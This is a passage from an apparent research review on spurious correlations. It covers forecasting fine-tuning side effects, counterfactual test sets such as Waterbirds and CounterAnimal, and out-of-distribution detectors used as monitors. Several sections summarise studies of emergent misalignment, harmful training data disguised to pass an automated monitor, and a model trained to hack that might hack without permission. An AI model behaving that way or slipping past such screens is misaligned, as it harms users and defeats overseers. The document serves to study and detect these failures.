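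Many of these datasets contained examples of the failure itself, disguised well enough to pass an automated monitor, so they are an easier case than the bird names. The study measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers to these may not match how it behaves in open conversation.

### Forecasts from a model's activations

A keyword search, as mentioned earlier, found no risk in any of the tests in *From Data to Behavior*. That study's own method looks at how the model represents the data. It runs the model, before any fine-tuning, on the training examples and averages its activations at the last token of each. It then adds this average to the activations while the model answers test questions:

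ã = a + α × h

Here a is the model's normal activation, h is the average from the training data, and α sets how strongly to add h. The forecast is how often the altered model shows the behaviour. On Qwen3-14B, forecasting took roughly a fifth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning.

The test datasets seemed unrelated to the preferences they were meant to cause. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, as the percentage of answers that named each favourite:

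| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panda** | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| **United Kingdom** | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| **Ronald Reagan** | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| **New York City** | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of the effect correctly in three of four cases and its size roughly correctly in two. It forecast a mild preference for Reagan, but the model named him nearly every time. It got the direction wrong for New York City, an anomaly the researchers acknowledge and leave to future work.

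Even these results overstate the method's accuracy, because the researchers tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best one. The forecast depends heavily on α. In one test with four training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 15.6% at α = 1, 17.6% at α = 2 and zero at α = 3, where the model starts to produce nonsense. Before fine-tuning the model, no one can know which value will give the closest forecast. A fairer test would choose α using some datasets and apply it unchanged to others.

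In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) forecast which prompts will bring out misalignment in a fine-tuned model. They average the original model's activations over the training prompts and measure how far each test prompt lies from that average. The fine-tuned model tended to give more harmful answers to closer prompts. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for models without the fine-tuning.

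The study groups up to 20 prompts at a time and uses whichever layer of the model gives the best result, so single answers are probably harder to predict than the correlation suggests. The finding fits conditional misalignment well, since in both cases the problems are worst near the training context. But the distance can't show whether a dataset is dangerous, because even a harmless dataset has an average position.

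*Persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are meant to help with that. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method takes the difference between a model's activations when told to be evil and when told to be kind, and uses it as a direction for "evil". Before fine-tuning, a developer can check whether the training answers lie further along this direction than the model's own answers to the same prompts, and inspect the ones that stand out. This can catch examples that contain no suspicious words. Like compositional interference, the method requires access to the model's activations, and someone has to choose the trait in advance.

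It is unclear whether one direction can cover every kind of harmful data. Li and colleagues extracted misalignment directions from fine-tuned models. In the OLMo model, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. These were not persona vectors, so the result doesn't refute that method, but a developer should test a screen that uses one direction on more than one kind of data before trusting it.

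### What concept counts can add

Counting how often concepts occur together in the fine-tuning data can help predict where a side effect will appear. If an auditor can mark the doubtful examples, even roughly, a grid of these counts will show which subjects, formats and instructions appear only in those examples. Both the fish recipes and the Python format would be on this list. The list can be long, and feature strength might help rank it, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether stronger concepts make stronger triggers.

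The list of concepts should include the form of the examples as well as their subject. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, the content stayed the same, but the misalignment rate was on average 52.5% lower in the code format. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a difference in length between the good and bad answers largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Length is easy to count, but an auditor who looked only at subject matter would miss it.

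Labeling the data with what the user asked for would distinguish the original study's two sets of insecure code and also identify the classroom setting as a context to test.

Co-occurrence counts from the pretraining data might sometimes suggest which side effect to expect. A developer could look up a fine-tuning dataset's unusual terms in the pretraining data and see what they co-occur with. If old bird names appear mostly in nineteenth-century text, for example, this search would show it. Ye and colleagues' collection would be a good place to test the method, because the side effects are already known. A forecaster would have to rank the eight behaviours by how strongly they are associated with the dataset's terms, then check whether the ranking predicts the side effects better than guessing.

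The effects of pretraining text about AI may be easier to forecast, because the text describes the relevant behaviour explicitly. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues argue that training a model on many accounts of misaligned AI can make it more misaligned. It would be easy to count how often documents about AI also mention deception or resistance to shutdown, but using that count to predict how often a model will deceive would require training several models on different amounts of such text.

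A count would probably find nothing in either kind of number-sequence data, since the numbers have no evident link to the animal or tree. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe, and a developer should still fine-tune a small model on the dataset and test that model on subjects the data never mentions.

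## Testing the combinations the count has flagged

If a count shows that brooms on beaches are rare in the training data, the tester still has to check whether the model fails on them. This requires *counterfactual compositions*, which are inputs built to contain a combination that is rare or absent in the training data. The tester also needs inputs with the usual combinations, because a low score for brooms on beaches is weak evidence that the combination is the problem if the model does badly on everything photographed on a beach.

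### Comparing all four cells

The best-known test of this kind is Waterbirds, which dates from 2019. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. Most of the training images show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, while the test images cover all four combinations. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports how often OpenAI's CLIP got the bird right in each cell:

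| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| **Waterbird** | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| **Landbird** | 90.5% | 99.1% |

A landbird on water is an unusual sight, yet CLIP did slightly better on those images than on waterbirds on water. Someone who compared only these two cells would conclude that unusual backgrounds do no harm. It makes more sense to compare each kind of bird with itself. The unusual background cost 18.2 percentage points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, and the average is

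½ [(88.3 − 70.1) + (99.1 − 90.5)] = 13.4 points

Averaging the two falls in accuracy cancels out any fixed advantage that one kind of bird, or one background, has over the other. But when accuracy is close to 100%, a fall measured in percentage points can obscure a large relative rise in errors. Landbird errors rose about tenfold, from 0.9% to 9.5%, while waterbird errors rose less than threefold.

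The comparison works only if nothing else differs between the cells, which is hard to achieve. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) found that shifting an image's hues or hiding random objects was enough to change the predictions of image–text models. Each way of obtaining inputs tends to introduce its own unwanted differences.

### Finding photographs

Existing photographs have no paste marks, and the combinations in them really occur. But when an animal's surroundings change, other things usually change too.

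Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test called CounterAnimal from recent photographs on iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wild species. They removed unclear photographs, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and kept animals for which one CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each animal, they put photographs with the highest-accuracy background in an "easy" group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in a "hard" group. The test covers 45 kinds of animal, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

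The CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy for vultures was 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole collection, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 37.0%.

That last figure is probably too high, because the researchers used this model's answers to form the groups. Any background on which it happened to do badly was more likely to end up in the hard group. Three CLIP models with the same design but different training data fell by 22 to 24 points. A tester should choose the images before seeing the model's answers, or confirm the result on new images.

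Wang and colleagues also tested models trained only on ImageNet and concluded that these were more robust. The difference is smaller when both kinds of model do equally well on the easy photographs:

| Accuracy on easy photographs | CLIP model | Fall | ImageNet model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **73%** | ViT-B/16, LAION-400M | 20.9 points | VGG-11 | 17.3 points |
| **80%** | ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 16.1 points | ViT-B/32 | 15.5 points |
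| **85%** | ViT-L/14, OpenAI data | 15.1 points | ViT-B/16 | 10.0 points |
| **89%** | ViT-L/14, DataComp-1B | 9.4 points | ConvNeXt-L | 7.7 points |

In these four pairs, the CLIP model fell by only 0.6 to 5.1 points more than the ImageNet model, so most of the fall is not specific to CLIP's training data. The hard photographs may be harder for any model, or ImageNet may contain many of the same couplings, since its polar bears are presumably on snow too.

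Two follow-ups suggest that backgrounds explain only part of the fall in accuracy. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) blocked CLIP from using one region of an image at a time and measured which regions contributed most to its chosen label. They counted an error as background-driven if those regions lay mostly in the background. Their CLIP model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. On that measure, backgrounds account for about 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the groups. About 60% of the errors were confusions between classes that look alike.

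This method could miss some errors that backgrounds cause. If CLIP labels a polar bear on grass a "brown bear", the bear probably contributes most to that label, but the grass may be why CLIP chose "brown bear" over "polar bear".

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) checked this more directly by separating the animal from its background before classifying it. For two of the stronger CLIP models, this left the gaps between easy and hard photographs almost unchanged, at about 10 and 6 points. In those cases, the animals themselves must look different in the two groups. Flamingos are a likely example, because the easy photographs show them in water and the hard ones show them against the sky, where they are usually flying. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that the flamingos' poses differ.

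CounterAnimal shows that CLIP does worse on some animals in some settings, but it does not test whether training data can predict those failures. Wang and colleagues formed the groups using a model's accuracy, so someone would still have to count how often the same animals and backgrounds appear together in the captions and check whether the rare pairs match the hard groups.

### Editing photographs

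Image editing solves the flamingo problem because it can put the same bird in the same pose on every background. To build their test, COVAR, Agarwal and colleagues took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a railway track and a kitchen. CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.8 percentage points lower on the edited images than on the original photographs. Accuracy barely fell for three classes but fell by more than 50 points for three others.

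The average mixes the effect of the new setting with the effect of the editing, because the originals had not been through the editing model. If the editing blurred a swan's neck or lit the bird wrongly, the damage would count as sensitivity to backgrounds. Comparing edited images with each other would avoid this. A swan moved to a different lake should be as badly damaged as one moved to a kitchen, so the difference in results between them is better evidence about the setting.

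The same remedy works for cut-outs, which can have hard edges, odd shadows or the wrong size. In Waterbirds and ImageNet-Paste, the images of usual combinations are composites too. A tester should still look at the results cell by cell, because a duck cut out of a pond may have a rim of water around it, which would help the model only when the duck is on land.

### Generating altered objects

An image generator can produce scenes that nobody has photographed, but it too has learned from training data. When Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.0 Flash for an Audi with five circles in its logo for *Vision Language Models are Biased*, they often got the usual four. If such an image were used to test for five circles, a model that correctly counted four would be marked wrong. These mismatches, which are also a concern for GenPairs, are likely to be worst for the pairs that a count flags,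 because the generator has probably rarely seen them either.

Vo and colleagues dealt with it by checking every image by hand. Their test changes one detail of something familiar, for example by adding a leg to an animal, a fourth stripe to an Adidas shoe or an extra row to a chessboard. They asked five leading models of early 2025 neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. Their accuracy averaged 17% on the altered images and 2% on animals with an extra leg.

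Poor counting does not explain this well, because 76% of the answers would have been right for the familiar version. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. Removing or changing the background raised accuracy to 38%, presumably because there were fewer cues to what the object was. The visual information also seems to have been available, since a simple classifier trained on the output of the models' vision encoders got the number of legs right 95% of the time.

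Their main comparison fills only two cells of the grid: a familiar object with its usual number and the same object with another number. Testing the models on one made-up logo with three stripes and another with four would show how well they count stripes when there is no usual answer to rely on.

Newer models do much better on this test, but their scores vary widely. ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0*, a page comparing the company's models with others, gives scores of 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro. A later ByteDance Seed table lists 42.8% for GPT-5.4, 73.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 80.6% for an updated Seed2.0 Lite. The tables don't specify which questions they cover, so the comparison with the original 17% is rough. Still, models that were close on many other tests differ here by 30 points or more. A failure in one model is therefore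 weak evidence about another, even if their training data is similar.

### Rewriting text and changing the rules

To test the Spanish code classifier, a tester could translate the comments and variable names in the Spanish code into English, and translate the English prose into Spanish. Each passage then has a partner with the same content. But translations may be longer than the originals and read less naturally, so the classifier could be responding to the translation and not to the language. To guard against this, the tester could translate some Spanish passages into English and back, so that both languages contain translated text. The tester could also train a simple classifier on length alone, and if it can tell the cells apart, they are not yet well matched.

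Topic can differ in the same way. If a language model generates all four cells from scratch, as in most of the feature-strength contests, it may write beginners' exercises for the Spanish code and business software for the English. Giving it the same list of topics for every cell would help prevent this.

*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* gives an example in which the missing cell matters for safety. Suppose a developer trains a model to hack during cybersecurity challenges, and the instruction to hack appears only in those challenges. The model might learn to hack whenever code looks vulnerable, whether or not it was told to. A tester should therefore give it the same challenges without permission to hack. Deleting the instruction would also shorten the prompt, so it is better to replace it with one of similar length, such as a request to describe the code's weaknesses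 without exploiting them.

Reasoning tasks can also have a usual version and a rare one. In 2023, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues took 11 tasks and changed an assumption in each. For example, 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9, where a column carries at nine. GPT-4 and other models of the time could often do the altered tasks, but did consistently worse on them than on the originals. The researchers also asked simpler questions about each new rule to check whether the models had understood it.

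Base 9 might be harder than base 10, so a gap between them does not prove that rarity caused it. A better test compares bases 9 and 11 with bases 8 and 16, which are about as difficult but much more common in text because programmers use them often. The models did better in bases 8 and 16. Current models are so much stronger at mathematics that the 2023 scores are a poor guide to how they would perform, but the same comparison would work just as well for any task with both common and rare variants.

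### How many inputs to use

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on a common cell and the tester wants to know whether it falls to 80% on a rare one. The usual standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference, and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of inputs needed in each cell is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.8)² = 196

so about 200. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The answer depends heavily on the size of the fall:

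| Accuracy in the common cell and the rare cell | Inputs per cell |
|---|---|
| **90% and 50%** | about 20 |
| **90% and 80%** | about 200 |
| **90% and 85%** | about 680 |

It is sensible to start with 20 inputs per cell, which is enough to reveal a drop in performance as large as CLIP's on images of firemen beside a peafowl. More inputs are worth adding only where a smaller drop would matter.

Using all four cells takes more inputs because chance affects four scores instead of two. The tester needs about 340 inputs per cell to show that moving from a kitchen to a beach lowers accuracy by 10 points more for brooms than for some other object. Edited pairs, in which the same broom appears in both settings, take fewer. If the move turns 12% of the answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, about 110 pairs are enough to detect the 10-point fall.

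These figures assume that each input is separate evidence. Vo and colleagues' 273 images of animals with an extra leg were 91 pictures at three sizes each, so 91 is the safer number to use. COVAR's 33,000 images come from 1,650 photographs. *VLM Reality Check* (2026) automatically removes near-duplicates from its test images, because repeated images can inflate a model's score.

Testing many flagged pairs also produces false alarms. With 100 pairs and no real falls, about five would look significant at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% by 100 would fix this, but detecting a 10-point fall would then take about 470 inputs per cell instead of 200. Retesting just the pairs that looked bad, using new data, usually requires fewer inputs in total.

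### When a good average hides a failing group

Developers often skip such tests because of a pattern called *accuracy-on-the-line*. When researchers test many models, those that are more accurate on familiar data also tend to be more accurate on new data. If that were true of every kind of input, a developer could pick the model with the best ordinary test score. Some researchers have taken the pattern as a sign that spurious correlations rarely do much harm in practice.

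The pattern can hold overall and still fail for a large group. In this invented example, the new data contains 80% ordinary patients and 20% unusual ones:

| Model | Familiar data | Ordinary new patients | Unusual new patients | All new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 90% | 85% | 40% | 76% |
| **B** | 80% | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| **C** | 70% | 65% | 60% | 64% |

Model A performs best on familiar data and on the new patients as a whole, but worst on the unusual patients. This could happen if it gained some of its accuracy by relying on a coupling that does not hold for them.

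Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such groups. It works in three steps:

1. **Train many models on the familiar data.** The researchers used between 710 and 4,200 for each dataset, with different designs and settings.
2. **Record every answer.** For each model and each new example, note whether the model was right.
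3. **Search for a subset.** For a chosen number of examples, find the ones for which accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the subset have the most negative correlation across models.

Searching through so many subsets could produce a negative correlation by chance, so the researchers chose the examples using some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

The chest X-ray test used 1,800 models trained on four collections to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The models were then tested on 71,433 X-rays from a hospital system outside the training data. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on new ones was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%). Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs or with an enlarged central chest area.

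The size of the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied a lot between datasets. For cancer detection on tissue slides, it was about 35,000 of 129,838 images from one hospital and 60,000 of 146,722 from another. For a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it was only 6% of the new images.

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone don't support a claim that strong. At a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on familiar data explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset, so the best model will often rank somewhere in the middle there.

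The subsets are not just the hardest examples or the most unfamiliar-looking ones. The correlation was close to zero on the examples that the models got wrong most often, and it stayed strongly positive on random subsets. It was often positive when Salaudeen and colleagues picked the images that CLIP represented as furthest from the training data.

Wrong or inconsistent labels are harder to rule out. If the new hospital labels some X-rays by a different convention, a model that has learned the old convention well will be marked wrong on more of them than a worse model. A radiologist could check for this by relabelling a sample from the subset without seeing the original labels.

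Earlier studies disagreed about how common inverse relationships are. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found them on the tissue slides and on four of five other datasets, although a previous large study had found none. OODSelect helps explain the disagreement, because the result depends on which models and examples the researchers average over.

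Accuracy on familiar data therefore predicts reasonably well which model will do best on average at a new hospital, but not which will do best for a particular group of patients there. The pneumonia study is a reason to expect this, because tying the disease more closely to one hospital raised the score on familiar patients and lowered it on those in Indiana.

Few developers can train thousands of models, and OODSelect also needs labelled data from the new setting. A count is an easier way to find cells worth testing. A developer choosing between ten candidate models could test them all on the cells the count has flagged and compare that ranking with the ranking on ordinary test data. If the order reverses for a cell that will matter in use, the model with the best score on ordinary test data is probably the wrong choice.

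## Detecting unfamiliar combinations after release

Nobody can test every rare combination before release, so some will first appear in a user's input. A monitor that detected them could withhold the model's answer or send the input to a person. The usual tool is an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which scores how familiar each input looks and flags those that score below a cut-off.

Most of these detectors look for new kinds of objects, such as an aeroplane shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. A broom on a beach is different, because the training data had plenty of brooms and plenty of beaches. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (2025) calls a combination "compositionally out-of-distribution" if each concept in it appeared in the training data but the combination did not.

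### How detectors score familiarity

The simplest score is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability that a classifier gives to its most likely label:

MSP(x) = max_c [ exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j) ]

Here z_c is the classifier's raw score, or logit, for label c. Detectors for CLIP often replace these logits with the similarities between an image and a caption for each label.

The *energy* score uses the logits without turning them into probabilities:

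energy score(x) = ln Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose one input has logits of 8 and 0, and another has 2 and −6. The MSP is 0.9997 for both, because it depends only on the difference between the logits. The energy scores are 8.0 and 2.0, so the second input looks less familiar.

A third kind of score measures how far the model's activations for an input, h, lie from those for its training data. The *Mahalanobis distance* is a common choice:

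d²(x) = min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how activations usually vary within a class. A large distance in a direction that varies a lot therefore counts for little. Other detectors use the distance to the nearest training examples.

Developers usually set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The *miss rate* is the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. AUC here measures how well a score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

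### Why a new pairing can pass

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that MSP measures how unsure a classifier is about which of its labels to choose, that distance measures how unusual its activations are, and that neither measures unfamiliarity. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. When they then showed it dogs, the Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUC of only 0.537.

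A new pairing can be just as hard to notice. The lie detector classified a false passage about ocean tides as truthful at odds of 270 to 1, a maximum softmax probability (MSP) of 0.996. A cut-off strict enough to flag that passage would probably flag many ordinary ones. MSP should work better when two coupled concepts have similar feature strengths, since the classifier's confidence is then more likely to be low. But a low MSP is weak evidence of an odd pairing, because a classifier can split the probability between two labels for a photograph of a cat beside a dog, however common that pair is.

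A detector that measures an input's distance from its class average can catch some new pairings. Suppose a network describes each photograph with two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background. Cows average (3, 3) and camels (−3, −3), so a cow in a desert is (3, −3), which is 6 units from the average cow. If backgrounds within a class have a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance in standard deviations is 36. If they have a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because some of the cows were in barns or on roads, it is (6/3)² = 4. For two independent, normally distributed numbers, the 95% cut-off is 5.99, so the detector flags the cow only in the first case.

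Knowing in advance which directions matter would help. Li and colleagues found that using only the most informative directions raised the AUC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image worked poorly for others.

### When the background appears without the object

Coupling in the training data can make detection worse. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) trained classifiers on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. At 50%, the background gives no information about the bird.

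They then tested an energy detector on two kinds of images without birds. Some were land and water scenes, which shared their backgrounds with the training data. The others were unrelated, such as pictures of numbers. The table shows the miss rates, averaged over four training runs. The rates for the unrelated images are also averaged over three collections.

| Images | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
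|---|---|---|---|
| **Land and water without birds** | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| **Unrelated images** | 19.2% | 37.4% | 51.3% |

The empty landscapes were harder to detect than the unrelated images at every level of correlation. But as the correlation grew stronger, the miss rate rose by only about 14 points for landscapes, compared with 32 for unrelated images. The rise for landscapes is also less certain, because their miss rate typically varied by about 12 points between runs. The correlation cannot explain most of the difficulty of detecting landscapes, since the detector missed 60% of them even when the background was uninformative.

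The classifiers' answers show that they had learned to use the background. On average, they labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". Ming and colleagues found something similar with photographs of celebrities, where most of the people with grey hair in the training data were men. A classifier trained to recognise grey hair labelled 86.5% of bald men as grey-haired.

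Distance nearly solved the problem for unrelated images but helped much less with the familiar backgrounds. These are the miss rates at a 70% match for birds and roughly 80% for hair:

| Score | Empty landscapes | Unrelated to birds | Bald men | Unrelated to faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MSP** | 74.7% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 22.6% |
| **Energy** | 74.2% | 37.4% | 71.3% | 13.9% |
| **Mahalanobis distance** | 69.4% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 2.3% |

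Ming and colleagues also prove that a classifier can be confident about an input that contains nothing relevant to its labels. In their simplified model with two equally common classes, the probability of the first class for such an input is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βb))

where b is the strength of the background signal and β is the weight that the classifier gives it. With β = 1, a background signal of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. The proof shows that such inputs exist, but not how often a user would send one.

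None of these tests included a new pairing of a known bird with a known background. Ming and colleagues expect the classifier to get a known object right in a new setting, and regard detection as a separate task. Many benchmarks do the same. "Full-spectrum" tests of image detectors, for instance, count known objects in sketches or blurred photographs as familiar, so a detector loses points for flagging them. A good score on a standard benchmark is therefore little evidence that a detector will flag a cow on a beach.

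### Newer detectors

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) repeated this kind of test with 11 existing detectors on five datasets. MSP averaged an AUC of 0.619, and distance to the nearest training examples averaged 0.803. On a dataset of city and country cars, MSP scored 0.385, which is worse than chance, because the classifier was often more confident about scenes without a car than about real cars.

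Their own method groups each class's training images by the class average they most resemble, then measures a new image's distance to the nearest group. Its average AUC was 0.850, but only 0.616 on bald men. They also found that fine-tuning a network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for distance-based scores. A developer might therefore get better detection by running the monitor on a general-purpose network than on the fine-tuned classifier.

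CLIP seems to do much better on the same task. Zohrabi and colleagues report an AUC of 0.984 on Waterbirds for MCM, a detector that applies MSP to CLIP's similarities. But CLIP was not trained on Waterbirds, so the coupling in that dataset could not bias it. *COOkeD* (2025) cautions that researchers typically evaluate such detectors within CLIP's "comfort zone".

MCM did far worse when the parts of an object were familiar and only their arrangement was new. In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) generated pictures of everyday objects with a part in an impossible position. MCM had an AUC of 0.545 on these pictures and the energy score had 0.591, both close to chance.

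The paper's own detector, CoOD, reached an AUC of 0.942 on the deliberately surreal pictures but missed 46% of them at the usual cut-off. It uses a language model to list the parts of each object, finds those parts in the image, and compares their appearance and layout with training images. It processes 1.5 images per second, compared with 89 for MCM. The surreal pictures may differ from photographs in style as well as in arrangement, which could have made them easier to detect. On real photographs of objects that share parts with the training classes, CoOD's AUC was only 0.754.

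Detecting a misplaced handle is a different problem from detecting an ordinary object in the wrong place. According to *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (2026), detectors built on CLIP check for local defects but do not model whether a normal-looking subject fits its surroundings.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes OCO, the detector closest to a co-occurrence count. OCO divides an image's features into six parts, labels each part with one of the classifier's known classes, and checks whether the same set of labels occurred in any training image. It then calculates confidence differently depending on whether the image has a single label, a set of several labels found in training (a familiar set), or a set not found there (an unfamiliar set). In tests, 54.9% of ordinary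 photographs had a familiar set, while 67.9% of photographs of wild species from outside the known classes had an unfamiliar one.

OCO improved only slightly on other detectors. With the better of two underlying networks, its average AUC was 0.878, compared with 0.870 for the next best method. The benefit of the lookup also depended on the quality of the labels. Adding it lowered the average miss rate from 30.7% to 28.2%, but raised it from 36.0% to 41.8% when Dai and colleagues removed the training step that keeps the six parts aligned with real objects.

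The labels are often wrong because OCO can only assign known classes. In one image it labelled a person's arms "basset", a breed of dog. Wrong labels can help detect new objects because they tend to form odd sets, but they also make the sets a poor record of what is in the picture. Dai and colleagues tested OCO on new classes, not on new pairings of known ones.

### Using the co-occurrence table as a monitor

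A developer who has counted the concepts in the training data could look up each new input in the same table:

1. **Mark the concepts.** Run the tagger that marked the training data on the incoming input.
2. **Find the rarest pair.** Look up the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair of concepts and take the lowest.
3. **Route the input.** If the lowest PMI is below a cut-off, send the input to a person or a stronger model.

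In the Spanish code example, the training data had no English code, although 500 passages would be expected by chance. Adding 1 to both counts gives a PMI of ln(1/501) = −6.2, so the monitor would flag English code however confident the classifier was. The monitor needs its own way to recognise code, since the classifier may have learned to recognise only Spanish. The monitor would flag most of the code that users send, so the developer should retrain the classifier.

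For images, the table is small, and the main ongoing work is tagging every input. For a language model, the monitor may need to search the whole training text.

### The closest test so far

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related monitor for factual answers. Before the model answers, the system checks how common the names in the question are in the training text, and searches Wikipedia if they are rare. A small language model then extracts the claims from each sentence the model writes, and infini-gram counts how often the two names in each claim appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If any pair has a count of zero, the system searches for evidence and rewrites the sentence.

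In one example, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. It named the right director, Xawery Żuławski, but gave his mother as "Anna Żuławski". Those two names never appeared together in the training text, so the system searched for his mother and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

On a set of questions that require several facts, OLMo-2-7B answered 20.1% correctly without searching, 25.3% with the best competing method and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG. QuCo-RAG's accuracy fell to 27.6% without the check on written sentences. The same counts also helped models trained on other data. GPT-5-chat answered 59.7% of these questions correctly with QuCo-RAG and 51.0% with the best competing method.

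The count still missed about half of the errors. Min and colleagues examined 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets and found that the count flagged 52% of the false sentences in one set and 47% in the other. In most of the missed sentences, the two names did appear together in the training text, but in a different relationship. Searching for the claim's exact wording as well raised detection to 77–81% but required 39–51% more searches.

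The result does not carry over easily to a monitor that sends inputs to people. Used alone, the co-occurrence check triggered an average of 1.8 searches per question. Unnecessary searches do little harm, but if each trigger went to a person instead, answering the question directly would be less work for that person. The error analysis covered only wrong answers, so it provides no false-alarm rate. The index of OLMo-2's training text takes up about 28 terabytes, although a compressed version is much smaller.

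### Where the table would fail

Like the original count, the monitor can detect only concepts on its list. It can also miss a new arrangement of familiar concepts, as QuCo-RAG did when two names appeared together in the wrong relationship.

Tagging errors would probably do more harm here than in the original count, where a few mistakes among thousands of examples hardly matter. The monitor uses only the oddest pair in each input, and a single false tag can create that pair. Missed tags are just as serious. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, tested 18 image–text models and found that they did worse when an object was unexpected in its setting or missing from a setting where it was expected. A tagger with the same weakness could overlook the broom on the beach.

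Detailed inputs would also cause more false alarms. Suppose each pair in an ordinary photograph has a 1% chance of falling below the cut-off, independently of the others. A photograph with five concepts has 10 pairs and a 10% chance of being flagged, while one with ten concepts has 45 pairs and a 36% chance. The developer could reduce this problem by setting a separate cut-off for each number of concepts, using ordinary inputs held back from training.

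In text, an exact phrase can be absent from the training data even when the idea is common. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* found that between 39% and 55% of the key phrases in three sets of questions never occurred in the training corpus. One of the missing phrases was "macos operating system". Flagging every missing phrase would therefore be of little use, and a monitor should count concepts instead.

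Even with perfect tags, most rare pairs may be harmless. For CLIP, flagging the images with the lowest PMI would catch barely more errors than flagging images at random. The table is more promising for flagging inputs in an empty cell that a classifier is known to get wrong, since most of those flags would be real errors. A stronger model would help only if it handled that cell better, which the developer can check with the inputs built for pre-release testing.

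Nobody appears to have tested the full scheme, with PMI as the score and a person or stronger model handling the flagged inputs. A fair test would use new pairings of known concepts, flag the same number of inputs with the table as with MSP, and compare how many of the model's errors each method flagged. It should also count the errors flagged by at least one of the two, because even if the table found fewer errors than MSP, it could be worth running if it found the confident mistakes that MSP misses.

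## Issuing the forecast, scoring it and acting on it

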